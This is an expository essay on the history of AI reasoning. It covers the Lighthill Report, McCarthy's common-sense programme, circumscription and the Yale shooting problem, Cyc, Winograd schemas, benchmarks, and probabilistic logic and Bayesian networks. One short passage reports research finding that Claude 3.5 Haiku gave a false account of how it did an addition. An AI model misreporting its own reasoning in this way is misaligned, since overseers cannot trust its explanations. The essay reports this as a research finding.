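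They therefore wanted to replace the usual hierarchy, in which each stage passes its results up to the next, with a "heterarchy" in which any stage could check another's results or redirect its work. A program by Arnold Griffith already did a little of this. Its first pass over an image often missed real lines but seldom reported false ones. A second stage then looked for regions with implausible shapes, worked out where lines were probably missing, and had the program run slower, more careful tests only in those places.

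Minsky and Papert judged that AI programs were already quite advanced by human standards on "toy" problems such as puzzles and games, but hardly approached the competence of a small child on anything that required an understanding of space, time or people's desires. One theory was that programs needed more computational power, including better search algorithms, and another was that they needed better ways of expressing and organising knowledge. Minsky and Papert leaned towards the second, though they doubted that the two could really be separated.

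Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician, judged the field from outside. Britain's Science Research Council asked him for a personal view, which he formed in two months of reading and conversation. It appeared with replies from other scientists as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). He divided AI research by its purpose:

| Category | Purpose | Lighthill's verdict |
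|---|---|---|
| A, advanced automation | Replace people at specific tasks | Respectable progress, but far less than researchers had hoped |
| C, computer-based study of the nervous system | Explain how brains and minds work | Respectable progress, mainly of use to psychology |
| B, building robots | Link A and C by imitating human abilities in small artificial worlds | Failure, which cast doubt on AI as a single field |

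Even within automation, Lighthill found that programs succeeded only when their designers had built in a great deal of knowledge about the task, as with one that worked out chemical structures from laboratory measurements. Machine translation had produced little of use despite enormous spending, and handwriting recognition seemed "completely out of reach". He blamed much of the disappointment on the "combinatorial explosion", the increase in possible combinations as a program's store of knowledge grows.

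The best counterexample was SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's program at MIT, which could discuss a simulated table of coloured blocks in ordinary English and rearrange the blocks. Lighthill admired it but thought the same combinatorial explosion would prevent it from handling a much wider range of subjects. Minsky and Papert had also warned that it would do less well if the user changed the subject.

Several of these verdicts held up for a long time. Lighthill reported that researchers generally believed highly general systems able to learn over a large body of knowledge would not arrive in the twentieth century, and none did. The verdict on handwriting held up less well, since banks were using neural networks to read the amounts on cheques by the late 1990s.

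McCarthy's main objection, in *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”*, was that the categories left out the field's central subject, the structure of problem solving itself, whether a person or a machine does it. Minsky's five areas belong almost entirely to that subject. McCarthy added that AI researchers had recognised the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and Minsky's 1961 article, which is largely about ways to reduce it, supports this. But he agreed that the field had serious faults, including too many papers that announced a computer had done something new without explaining how. He also mentioned a £250 bet, which he lost, that chess programs would surpass a good amateur's standard by 1978. The report damaged academic confidence in AI in Britain for almost a decade.

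### Learned evaluation and learned properties

Computers mastered chess partly through the speed that Samuel had disparaged. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could examine about 200 million positions a second. Its scoring formula relied heavily on features that people had chosen.

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself, without human games or a list of features. Its neural network takes in a position and gives a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A search then concentrates on the moves the network rates highly, and usually chooses a better move than the network alone would. Training adjusts the network to match the search's choices and the results of the games, which improves the next search. This is close to Samuel's comparison of a direct score with a look-ahead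 score, but with a network in place of his weighted list. AlphaZero beat Stockfish, a leading chess program, while examining roughly a thousandth as many positions per second.

The turning point in image recognition came in 2012, when a deep network from the University of Toronto won the ImageNet contest with an error rate of 15%, compared with 26% for the runner-up, which used features designed by people. The network learned its own features from more than a million labelled photographs. It applied each small detector across the whole picture, so it did not have to relearn the same edge at every position. Minsky had complained in 1961 that randomly connected networks would need examples of a shape in nearly every size and position.

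### Credit assignment in neural networks

The Toronto network learned by backpropagation, which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized in 1986. After the network produces an answer, the algorithm works backwards from the error, layer by layer, and calculates for each connection how much the error would change if that connection were slightly stronger. This takes only a few times as much computation as producing the answer, even with billions of connections. Samuel's program could not assign credit to the parts of a judgment in this much detail.

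Adjusting the connections to reduce the error is hill climbing toward a minimum instead of a maximum, and Minsky had doubted that this method could do so much. He had also predicted that brain-like networks with little built-in structure would never come close to competing with deliberately designed programs at problem solving. The mesas probably turned out to be less of an obstacle because engineers had the machine adjust connection strengths instead of editing programs. A small edit to a program usually breaks it or does nothing, but a small change to a network's connection strengths usually makes its predictions slightly better or slightly worse. Minsky had allowed that a different way of deciding which attempts are close to each other might avoid the problem.

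Backpropagation doesn't by itself identify which of a thousand earlier steps led to a success. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions, addresses this problem. One approach, temporal-difference learning, extends Samuel's idea by adjusting each prediction of the outcome toward the next one.

Some recent language models are trained to reason with a much cruder rule. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a language model it had trained further with reinforcement learning. The model wrote a group of answers to each problem, and an automatic check scored them mainly on whether the final result was right. Training then made every word of an answer more likely if the answer scored above the group's average, and less likely if it scored below. This is almost the equal division of credit that Minsky had considered too weak for hard problems,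 yet R1-Zero's score on a demanding mathematics competition rose from about 16% to over 70%. DeepSeek also tried rewarding individual steps of reasoning but found the benefit too small to justify the extra computation.

R1-Zero's starting point is probably a large part of the explanation. Friedberg's program began with random instructions and almost never succeeded, so it had hardly anything to learn from. R1-Zero began as a model already trained on an enormous amount of text, and it could already solve some of the problems. Over many attempts, useful steps turn up more often in right answers than in wrong ones, even if the rule can't pick them out in any one answer. Training on text gave R1-Zero the "advanced resources, given initially" that Minsky had written a learning machine would need if it had neither a carefully graded series of problems nor something like the vast explorations of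 evolution.

### Prediction as compression

That earlier training on text is also the closest large-scale counterpart to Solomonoff's induction. According to information theory, if a model assigns probability *p* to the word that comes next, a good code based on the model needs about −log<sub>2</sub> *p* bits to record that word. A word with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 takes ten. The standard training of a language model minimises the total number of bits, so it searches for the model that gives the text the shortest code.

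In 2023 Grégoire Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this with Chinchilla, a model trained mainly on text. They used its predictions to compress other kinds of data. Chinchilla reduced patches of images to 43% of their original size and recorded speech to 16%. PNG and FLAC, standard formats designed for images and sound, reduced them to 59% and 30%.

These percentages leave out the size of Chinchilla itself, whose 70 billion connection strengths take up far more space than the test data. Under Solomonoff's theory they would count, because the program is part of the description. So the result is good evidence that a model trained to predict text also learns to find patterns in other data, but not that the model is a short description of any data.

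### Several areas in one model

Minsky and Papert had wanted separate modules that could interrupt and correct each other. A modern language model is more integrated, since it uses the same connection strengths for tasks that Minsky put under different headings. When such a model works on a hard problem, it recognises the kind of problem, proposes intermediate goals, tries an approach, notices a mistake and goes back, although nobody wrote a separate program for each of these steps.

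ARC-AGI-3 requires abilities from most of Minsky's five areas together. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on it in 2026 shows that one model can combine these abilities. But Astra did much worse without the adapter that preserved its reasoning, so it may depend on outside software to keep track of what it has worked out.

Of the five areas, progress remains least secure in planning. Minsky's calculation holds only if the intermediate goals lie on a path to the solution, and the goals a language model generates may not. OpenAI's agents still fail more often on longer tasks.

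## McCarthy's programme for common-sense reasoning

Minsky left logic and language out of his five areas, but John McCarthy built a research programme on them. He thought the main thing programs lacked was common sense, the ability to draw everyday conclusions about objects, people and events as almost any adult can. From the late 1950s into the 2000s he worked on a list of what a machine would need to have common sense, and the list grew as he found more things that ordinary logic could not do.

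### The advice taker

In *Programs with Common Sense*, McCarthy (1959) proposed a program called the advice taker. Users would improve it by telling it facts in a formal language, and would need little or no knowledge of how it worked. He defined a program as having common sense if it works out on its own enough of the immediate consequences of what it already knows and what it is told. He thought a program could learn something only if it could also be told it. Samuel's checkers program could adjust its weights, but McCarthy thought no existing scheme could discover an abstract principle of checkers strategy.

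He listed five features that a system would need to evolve human-level intelligence:

1. It can represent every possible behaviour.
2. It can express interesting changes in behaviour simply.
3. It can improve all but its most routine behaviour, including its own way of improving.
4. It has a concept of partial success, because clear successes are too rare on hard problems.
5. It can build procedures out of smaller ones, and can recognise which small ones are worth having.

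The advice taker was mainly an attempt at the second, which was missing from Friedberg's randomly generated programs.

McCarthy's example was a man at his desk who wants to get to the airport. The machine is told that the desk and the car are at home, that home and the airport are in the same county, and that a person can walk within the home and drive within the county. It deduces that the man can get to the airport by walking to the car and then driving, and concludes that he should walk to the car. The argument uses 17 premises.

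The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who was in the audience, called the idea half-baked. A machine with millions of facts in memory would first have to pick out those 17, and he doubted that any program could find the relevant facts for an arbitrary problem. He also asked why the man shouldn't take a taxi. McCarthy replied that the simple example already raised the conceptual difficulties, and that adding complexity would be easy once they were solved. He was too optimistic, and much of his later list concerns Bar-Hillel's problem of relevance.

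### Bounded and common-sense situations

McCarthy later described the difficulty in terms of an "informatic situation", meaning the kinds of information a person or program has and the ways it can reason with them. In a bounded informatic situation, someone has decided in advance what to take into account. *The Philosophy of AI and the AI of Philosophy* (McCarthy, 2006) gives the example of MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s. It had concepts for diseases, symptoms and drugs, but none for doctors or for events in time, so nobody could tell it that the previous patient with the same symptoms had died.

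In the common-sense informatic situation, nobody has set a boundary on which facts may be relevant. For example, a woman choosing meat for dinner remembers that her son, who likes steak, is flying in that afternoon. She decides to check whether his plane is on time, so airline telephone numbers become relevant to buying meat.

A longer example is a physics exam question that asks students to find the height of a building using a barometer. The intended answer is to compare the air pressure at the top and bottom. A student could also drop the barometer from the roof and time its fall, compare its shadow with the building's, or offer it to the janitor in exchange for the height. No list of facts drawn up beforehand would be enough to grade every answer a student might think of.

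McCarthy thought that almost all experimental AI had dealt with bounded situations. When a program built for such a situation encounters something its designers left out, they can redesign it, but a person has to cope without that help.

### The list of problems

In his 1996 paper *From Here to Human-Level AI*, McCarthy set out the main obstacles and argued that any approach would face them, whether or not it used logic. He also doubted that an intelligent program would have a separate structure for each obstacle. His list therefore mostly describes what a system must cope with, even though he used logic to work on the items.

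One of these problems is how to deduce what an action leaves unchanged. Suppose someone paints a red box blue and then moves it from the house to the garden. If a program has only the axioms that painting changes an object's colour and moving changes its position, it can't deduce that the box is still blue, because the axioms don't rule out that moving the box changed its colour. McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named this the frame problem in 1969. A programmer could add an axiom for every property that each action leaves unchanged, but 100 actions and 1,000 properties would require almost 100,000 axioms.

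Actions also raise two related problems. The qualification problem is that nobody can list everything an action depends on. For example, passengers need to wear clothes to board a plane, but no travel agent mentions it. The ramification problem concerns the side effects of actions, such as a spoon moving when someone moves the cup it is in.

Solving these problems requires nonmonotonic reasoning, in which a new fact can overturn an earlier conclusion. Classical logic does not allow this, because adding a premise never removes a conclusion, but people reason this way all the time. For example, if a customer orders a birdcage and the builder leaves off the top, the customer can refuse to pay, because the builder should have assumed that the bird could fly. If the bird was a penguin, the customer should have said so.

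Such reasoning can fail badly. Lord Kelvin used the Earth's heat to estimate that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. His calculation was correct, but he had assumed that he knew of every source of heat, and nobody had yet discovered radioactivity.

Elaboration tolerance is the ability to take in a new fact about a problem without starting again. McCarthy (2003) illustrates it in *Elaboration Tolerance* with a puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two. If cannibals ever outnumber missionaries on either bank, they eat them. A student can write a program that describes each position with three numbers (missionaries, cannibals and boats on the first bank) and finds a solution that takes 11 crossings.

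The puzzle could be changed so that there is one oar on each bank and two people need both oars to row across, or so that one of the missionaries is Jesus, who can walk on water. A person needs only an extra sentence to understand either change, but the student's program cannot represent an oar, so someone would have to rewrite it. McCarthy called this kind of rewriting "education by brain surgery". He added that researchers using other methods would face the same problem, though maybe they had not noticed it yet.

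The list also includes approximate concepts. Nobody can say exactly which rocks belong to Mount Everest, but Hillary and Tenzing definitely climbed it in 1953. McCarthy thought that looking for precise definitions of such concepts was a waste of time, and that machines had to be able to draw firm conclusions without them.

Formalized contexts let a system represent the setting in which a statement is true. For example, Holmes is a detective in the context of Conan Doyle's stories but a judge in the context of American legal history. The system must be able to enter a context, reason inside it and leave it.

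Introspection means a system knows something about its own mental state. By about age five, for example, a child who finds crayons in a sweet box can remember thinking it held sweets.

### Birds that fly unless they are abnormal

McCarthy's main tool for nonmonotonic reasoning was circumscription, which assumes that as few things as possible are abnormal. McCarthy (1985), in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, applies it to birds, a challenge that Minsky had set for supporters of logic. A simplified version needs four axioms:

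1. bird(*x*) ∧ ¬ab(*x*) → flies(*x*): a bird flies unless it is abnormal.
2. penguin(*x*) → bird(*x*): penguins are birds.
3. penguin(*x*) → ab(*x*): penguins are abnormal.
4. bird(Tweety): Tweety is a bird.

These axioms leave five possibilities for Tweety:

| Penguin? | Abnormal? | Flies? |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | Yes |
| No | Yes | No |
| Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No |

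In classical logic, a conclusion must hold in every row, so the premises don't settle whether Tweety flies. Circumscription keeps only the rows with no avoidable abnormality. This leaves the top row, in which Tweety flies.

Adding a fifth axiom, penguin(Tweety), leaves only the bottom two rows. Tweety is abnormal in both, so minimising abnormality rules out neither, and Tweety flies in only one of them. The conclusion that Tweety flies no longer follows, even though all the earlier axioms remain. Concluding that Tweety doesn't fly requires a further rule that penguins don't fly unless they are abnormal in a second way. This leaves room for an unusual penguin that does fly.

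In symbols, let *A*(ab, *z*) stand for all the axioms together, where *z* is the list of other predicates that may vary (here, "flies" and "penguin"). Circumscription replaces *A* with

*A*(ab, *z*) ∧ ∀ab′ ∀*z*′ [*A*(ab′, *z*′) → ¬(ab′ < ab)]

where ab′ < ab means that everything abnormal under ab′ is also abnormal under ab, but not the other way round. The second half therefore rules out any interpretation whose set of abnormal things could be made smaller.

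In McCarthy's full version, a thing is abnormal only in some aspect, so a penguin that can't fly is still assumed to have feathers. He preferred this method to numerical probabilities when the probabilities were unknown.

The method still needs a person to decide which predicates may vary. If no particular birds are named and the predicates for every kind of bird may vary, McCarthy's full axioms imply that there are no birds, since a world without birds has the fewest abnormalities.

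### The Yale shooting problem

McCarthy hoped that circumscription would also solve the frame problem. One would write a single axiom stating that a fact stays true after an event unless it is abnormal with respect to that event, instead of listing everything an action leaves unchanged. Circumscription would then minimise abnormality, so that facts were assumed to stay true unless the other axioms implied otherwise.

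Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, tested this at Yale on a short story in which someone loads a gun, waits, and then shoots a person who was alive at the start. The axioms state that loading the gun makes it loaded, and that shooting someone with a loaded gun kills them, which makes the event abnormal with respect to their staying alive. They mention no effect of waiting, so the gun should stay loaded and the person should end up dead.

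Two different histories turn out to be minimal:

| Gun after waiting | Person after the shot | The one abnormality |
|---|---|---|
| Loaded | Dead | The shot ends a life |
| Unloaded | Alive | Waiting unloads the gun |

Each history contains one unavoidable abnormality, which is the shot if the gun stays loaded and the wait if it doesn't. Because these abnormalities differ, neither history's set of abnormalities contains the other's, and circumscription rules out neither history. It yields only conclusions that hold in both, which don't settle whether the person is alive or dead.

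In the Tweety example, an axiom forced a particular bird to be abnormal, whereas here assuming that one event is normal makes another abnormal. Hanks and McDermott found the same result in two rival nonmonotonic logics, so the problem wasn't specific to circumscription.

People choose the intended history by following time forwards and assuming that each event is normal until something forces them to stop. Yoav Shoham built a logic around this idea, in which abnormalities happen as late as possible. It works for prediction but not for explaining the past. Suppose you leave your car in a car park for two nights and find it gone. Under this logic, the theft must have happened on the second night, although you have no reason to think that more likely than the first.

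Hanks and McDermott also objected that such repairs gave up the original attraction of circumscription, which was that a general rule would work without knowledge of the particular problem. If researchers have to work out the right answer before designing a logic to produce it, the logic explains little. In *temporal reasoning and default logic*, a message to McDermott, McCarthy (1986) conceded that circumscription with the existing axioms sometimes "doesn't do what we want". He did not yet know whether circumscription or the axioms needed to change.

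Logicians still disagreed about the example 12 years later. In an online exchange between Murray Shanahan and Hayes (1998, *Issue 98006*), Hayes said it had never seemed a problem to him. Shanahan wanted to separate the story about the gun from the difficulty it exposed in certain approaches to the frame problem.

By then researchers had several workable solutions. One lists everything that can change each property. For instance, a gun is loaded after an event if the event loaded it, or if it was already loaded and the event didn't unload it. The number of such axioms grows with the number of properties, rather than with the number of properties times the number of actions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, the technical problem is more or less solved. But McCarthy (2004) complained that this kind of solution had lost elaboration tolerance. Anyone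 who discovers a new way to unload a gun has to rewrite the old axiom.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a broader version of the frame problem that philosophers took up, which is how a reasoner can know that it has considered everything relevant. This is close to Bar-Hillel's question of 1958. People have no guaranteed way of knowing this either. They stop thinking at some point and are sometimes wrong.

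### Cyc

Common-sense reasoning needs facts as well as a logic. In 1984 Douglas Lenat began Cyc to write down the knowledge that encyclopedias leave out because every reader already has it, such as that people stop buying things once they die. The project started at a research consortium in Austin, Texas, and later moved to Lenat's company, Cycorp. Staff entered the knowledge by hand in a logical language and grouped it into "microtheories", a practical use of contexts. This let Cyc store the fact that Dracula is a vampire in fiction without contradicting the fact that vampires don't exist in real life.

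In 1986 Lenat estimated that the job would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. Yuxi Liu's 2025 history of the project puts the eventual total at about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. The labour was nearly six times the estimate. The number of assertions isn't directly comparable with the estimated number of rules, because the assertions include simple facts as well as rules.

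Cyc could make inferences that a keyword search would miss. When the computer scientist Vaughan Pratt visited in 1994, it answered a request for "someone relaxing" with a picture whose caption described men in beachwear holding surfboards. Pratt also tried everyday questions of his own, but Cyc lacked the knowledge to answer many of them. It later had some practical uses, including helping researchers at the Cleveland Clinic find suitable patients for their studies.

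Lenat had hoped that Cyc would eventually know enough to learn the rest by reading. In 2005, Cynthia Matuszek, Lenat and colleagues wrote that this original promise "has not yet been fulfilled". McCarthy agreed with them that the missing part was common-sense knowledge, not the ability to parse English. He supported building as much knowledge as possible into machines, but had said a year earlier that more Cyc axioms of the same kind would not produce human-level AI.

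Cycorp published few results on shared benchmarks, so it is hard to say exactly how far Cyc got. It never reached the stage of learning mostly by itself. Lenat died in 2023, and few others are likely to repeat the project's 2,000 person-years of work.

### The Winograd Schema Challenge

In 2011 Hector Levesque, a logician who worked on the same problems as McCarthy, proposed a test that did not depend on any particular method. Each item is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun, and changing one word changes the answer:

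- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big. What is too big?
- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too small. What is too small?

Both sentences have the same grammar, so a parser can't tell them apart. A reader has to know that a large object won't fit into a small container. Levesque named the test after Terry Winograd, who had used a similar pair of sentences in 1972.

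The designers wanted items that most people would find easy but that nobody could solve by counting which words often occur together. They gave "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast" as an example to avoid, because the association between "racecar" and "fast" is enough to guess what "it" refers to.

The first official competition took place in 2016, with a $25,000 prize for a program that got at least 90% right. The best entry scored 58% in the opening round, where guessing would have scored about 45%. People scored about 92% on the main published collection of 273 items.

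Language models soon did much better. In 2018 Trieu Trinh and Quoc Le replaced the pronoun with each candidate and had their models calculate which version was more probable. "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the trophy is too big" should be more probable than the version in which the suitcase is too big. Their system scored 63.7% on the 273 items. Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues reached 90.1% in 2019 with a model they had trained further on thousands of similar problems, and GPT-3 scored 88.3% in 2020 without such training.

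These results may overstate how much common sense the systems had. Paul Trichelair and colleagues judged that 37 of the 273 items could be answered by simple association. Trinh and Le's system scored 83.8% on those items but only 60.6% on the rest. Yanai Elazar and colleagues argued in 2021 that scoring the two sentences of a pair separately was too generous. When they gave credit only for getting both right, the language models they tested without special training did little better than chance.

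Contamination was another worry. OpenAI found that 45% of the items might overlap with GPT-3's training text, but GPT-3 scored only 2.6% lower on the remaining items. This suggests that memorised answers explain little of its result.

Sakaguchi's team had also released WinoGrande, a set of about 44,000 new problems, after filtering out those that a simple program could solve from word associations. The best models scored 79% at first, compared with 94% for people, and GPT-4 reached 87.5% in 2023. Word association therefore explains some of the early progress but explains the later scores poorly. In a 2023 review, Vid Kocijan and colleagues, including two of the challenge's original designers, accepted that AI systems had beaten the challenge but not that these systems had common sense.

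### Common-sense tests in 2025 and 2026

The older benchmarks no longer separate leading models, and some had serious flaws from the start. HellaSwag, a popular test, gives the beginning of a description of an everyday situation and asks the model to choose among four continuations. In 2025 Pavel Chizhov and colleagues replaced the beginnings with meaningless Latin filler, and models still made the same choice more than 65% of the time. Many of the items also contained grammatical errors or had more than one good answer. A high score on such a test is therefore weak evidence that a model has common sense, and a slightly higher score is weak evidence that it has more than another model.

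Newer tests pose familiar-looking problems whose answers depend on an everyday fact that is easy to overlook. Some SimpleBench questions seem to require a calculation that the physical situation makes pointless, such as counting ice cubes that would have melted in a hot pan. A small group of people averaged 83.7%. The best model scored about 42% in late 2024, and Gemini 3 Pro reached 76% in November 2025. Models have improved much since then, so the remaining gap has probably closed.

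In February 2026 a simpler question spread online: the car wash is 50 metres away and I want to wash my car, so should I walk or drive? The company Opper put it to 53 models, and 42 recommended walking. When Opper asked each model ten times, only five models answered correctly every time. About 72% of 10,000 people in an accompanying survey chose driving, so many people also get it wrong. The question illustrates the relevance problem, because the models certainly had the information that a car must be at the car wash to get washed. But one question can't measure common sense in general, and it stops being a good test once its answer is widely available online.

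River puzzles have caused similar trouble. In 2024, several leading models were told only that a man and a goat had to cross a river, and they added unnecessary trips from the well-known puzzle that also includes a wolf and a cabbage. These models could take in a new sentence without being redesigned, but they sometimes answered the familiar puzzle instead. McCarthy was right that other methods would also have to deal with elaboration tolerance.

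People who set reasoning tests also make mistakes. In 2025 Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on larger versions of a closely related puzzle. Alex Lawsen pointed out that the versions with six or more pairs of people had no solution with the boat provided, so no model could have passed them.

The right answers are also in some doubt. In 2025, Tuan Dung Nguyen, Duncan Watts and Mark Whiting compared models' judgments of everyday statements with those of a large group of people. People disagreed with each other more than the idea of common sense suggests, and most of the models agreed with the group less than the median person did. A model could do well by this standard and badly at solving puzzles, or the reverse.

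### Other means, and what they leave out

Large language models now do much of what McCarthy wanted from the advice taker. A user can change a model's behaviour by telling it something in English, without knowing how it works internally. The model can discuss Mount Everest without a list of its rocks, distinguish the two Holmeses and revise a conclusion about Tweety. Its developers didn't give it frame axioms or an abnormality predicate to do this. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the logical frame problem doesn't come up in the daily work of researchers who don't use symbolic representations.

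McCarthy allowed for this in 1996, when he wrote that something other than logic might work better. He later added that a learning system might reach human level without its builders understanding how to represent what it knows. His list can be read as a set of capabilities or as a plan to build intelligence out of logical axioms. Researchers have made enormous progress on the capabilities by other means and have mostly bypassed the plan. Formal logic has had more success in narrower areas, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* (2003) mentions robot planning and systems in which several agents reason about what the others know.

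A set of axioms is easier to correct than a language model. If a logical program concludes that a penguin can fly, an engineer can trace the conclusion to the missing axiom, add it and check what else changes. If a language model recommends walking to the car wash, an engineer can train it on the right answer, but the model contains no single sentence to correct, and it may still answer a slightly different question wrongly.

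Asking the model for its reasons is only a partial substitute. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the approximate total while another worked out the last digit. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one. This is one small calculation in an older model, but it shows that a model's fluent account of its reasoning can be false, which matters for McCarthy's requirement of introspection.

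Critics are therefore right that machines still lack reliable, inspectable common sense, though no earlier system had it either. Cyc was inspectable but contained too little knowledge to be reliable outside the areas it covered. In 2023, Gary Marcus and Lenat proposed having a language model suggest answers and a system like Cyc check them. The checker would still need axioms about whatever the user asked, and Cycorp spent decades writing such axioms.

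Inspectability is also a doubtful requirement for AGI, since nobody can read a person's common sense as a list of axioms. Reliability is harder to dismiss, because a machine that matches people must handle ordinary situations about as dependably as they do. A good average score can hide occasional mistakes that no sensible adult would make.

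## Probabilistic logic: how it works and why it was thought necessary

With McCarthy's nonmonotonic logic, a program can conclude that Tweety flies but can't express how likely that is. Probabilistic logic makes this possible by attaching probabilities to logical statements and using them to work out the probabilities of other statements. From the 1980s on, some researchers came to think that AI needed both logic and probability, whereas the speakers at Dartmouth in 2006 largely chose between them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013), the combination may look strange at first, since logic is about certain truths and probability is about uncertainty.

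### The objection of 1969 and the replies

McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, agreed that a reasoning program would eventually have to make statements about the probabilities of events, but they objected to attaching a numerical probability to every statement. It wasn't clear how to do this for statements containing "all" or "some" in a way that matched how strongly people believe them. People also don't usually have the information needed to choose the numbers, so a language that required numbers couldn't express what people know.

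Their tentative alternative was a set of operators without numbers, including "normally" and "probably". For example, dialling a friend's number normally leads to a conversation. A program could therefore conclude that dialling the number probably will, unless the program knows that the phone system is broken. Anything that followed from probable statements was also probable.

This last rule fails when there are many premises. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket will probably lose, so the rule implies that all of them will probably lose, which is impossible. McCarthy and Hayes expected contradictions like this and wanted them to trigger a search for the mistake, but in the lottery no premise is mistaken. Numerical probabilities avoid the contradiction because each ticket can have a 99.9% chance of losing while the chance that they all lose is zero.

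Designers of early medical programs avoided probability for a different reason. An expert working with the MYCIN team agreed that three observations made it 70% likely that an infection was *Streptococcus*, but was uneasy concluding that it was 30% likely not to be, because the observations were evidence for the bacterium and not against it. The team invented a separate scale, "certainty factors", to keep the two kinds of evidence apart. Cheeseman (1985), in *In Defense of Probability*, replied that the puzzle comes from ignoring the probability before the observations. If the probability of *Streptococcus* rose from 1% to 70%, the probability of something else fell from 99% to 30%, so the 30% doesn't imply that the observations are evidence against *Streptococcus*.

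Cheeseman also argued that probability can handle missing information. A doctor may never have seen a patient with a particular combination of symptoms, so there is no frequency to look up. But if a probability measures belief given some evidence, the doctor can still assign one. When the evidence doesn't determine a probability, Cheeseman would use the maximum-entropy distribution, which spreads probability as evenly as the known facts allow. Someone who knows that a die is loaded, but not towards which number, should give each number a probability of 1/6, as with a fair die. Unlike with a fair die, they should expect those probabilities to change after watching some throws.

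On this view, McCarthy's default rule about birds should be "most birds fly", which a program would weigh along with any other evidence about the bird. Someone still has to find all the probabilities and keep them consistent.

### Nilsson's possible worlds

Nilsson (1986), in *Probabilistic Logic*, worked out what follows from a logical argument when its premises are uncertain. In the simplest case, a possible world is a list of which basic statements are true and which are false. Two basic statements, A and B, give four worlds:

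| World | A | B | A implies B | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | True | *p*<sub>1</sub> |
| 2 | True | False | False | *p*<sub>2</sub> |
| 3 | False | True | True | *p*<sub>3</sub> |
| 4 | False | False | True | *p*<sub>4</sub> |

The four probabilities add up to 1, and the probability of any statement is the sum of the probabilities of the worlds where it is true. Suppose P(A) = 0.8 and P(A implies B) = 0.9. How likely is B?

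1. "A implies B" is false only in world 2, so *p*<sub>2</sub> = 1 − 0.9 = 0.1.
2. A is true in worlds 1 and 2, so *p*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub> = 0.8, which makes *p*<sub>1</sub> = 0.7.
3. Worlds 3 and 4 share the remaining 0.2, and the premises don't determine how.
4. B is true in worlds 1 and 3, so P(B) = 0.7 + *p*<sub>3</sub>. If *p*<sub>3</sub> is 0, P(B) is 0.7, and if *p*<sub>3</sub> is 0.2, P(B) is 0.9.

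So P(B) lies between 0.7 and 0.9. In general,

P(A) + P(A implies B) − 1 ≤ P(B) ≤ P(A implies B)

When both premises are certain, both bounds equal 1 and the rule reduces to ordinary logic. If a program needs a single number, maximum entropy splits the 0.2 evenly and gives P(B) = 0.8.

The probability of "A implies B" is easy to confuse with the probability of B given A, which is 0.7/0.8 = 0.875 in this example. The two can differ greatly. *Unifying Logic and Probability* (Russell, 2014) uses an example in which the chance of a burglary is 0.3%, that of an earthquake is 0.2%, and neither affects the other. "If there is a burglary, there is an earthquake" then has a probability of 99.7%, because it is false only when there is a burglary and no earthquake. The probability of an earthquake given a burglary is still 0.2%. An expert who gives a number for an "if" statement almost certainly means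 the conditional probability.

Nilsson's bounds partly address McCarthy and Hayes's objection, because someone who doesn't know a probability can leave it out and accept a wider range for the result. But the range can be too wide to be useful. If ten statements each have a probability of 0.9, the probability that all ten are true could be anything from 0 to 0.9.

The number of worlds is a bigger problem. Each new basic statement can be true or false in every existing world, so it doubles the number of worlds, and *n* basic statements give 2<sup>*n*</sup> worlds. Ten statements give 1,024 worlds, and 300 give more worlds than there are atoms in the observable universe. Logical connections between statements reduce the total. For instance, the sentences A, "A implies B" and B have eight combinations of true and false, but only the four in the table are consistent. Nilsson thought the full method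 could become impractical with only a dozen or so sentences. Computers are much faster now, but doubling a computer's capacity makes room for only one more basic statement.

### What Bayesian networks fixed

Pearl noticed that people find it hard to judge how likely a long list of statements is to be true together, but easy to say whether one thing directly affects another. Pearl (1986), in *Fusion, Propagation, and Structuring in Belief Networks*, built a method on this. A Bayesian network is a graph with an arrow to each variable from the variables that directly influence it, its "parents". Each variable has a small table with its probability for every combination of its parents' values. The probability of a whole world is the product of one entry from each table:

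P(*x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>*n*</sub>) = P(*x*<sub>1</sub> | parents of *x*<sub>1</sub>) × … × P(*x*<sub>*n*</sub> | parents of *x*<sub>*n*</sub>)

Russell's burglary example comes from Pearl and has a third variable, an alarm that either event can set off:

| Burglary | Earthquake | Probability of alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.9 |
| Yes | No | 0.8 |
| No | Yes | 0.4 |
| No | No | 0.01 |

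Adding up the probabilities of those of the eight possible worlds in which the alarm sounds gives 1.31%, of which 0.24 percentage points come from worlds with a burglary. If the alarm sounds, the chance of a burglary is therefore 0.24/1.31, or about 18%. If the radio then reports an earthquake, the chance of a burglary drops to 0.7%, because the earthquake is enough to explain the alarm. A new fact has undermined an earlier conclusion, as in nonmonotonic logic, but without a special rule for exceptions. In Nilsson's logic, by contrast, an extra premise can only narrow the range of possible answers.

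With three variables, the network needs six numbers, only one fewer than a full table. But a network of 50 yes-or-no variables with at most three parents each needs at most 400 numbers, while a full table needs about 10<sup>15</sup>.

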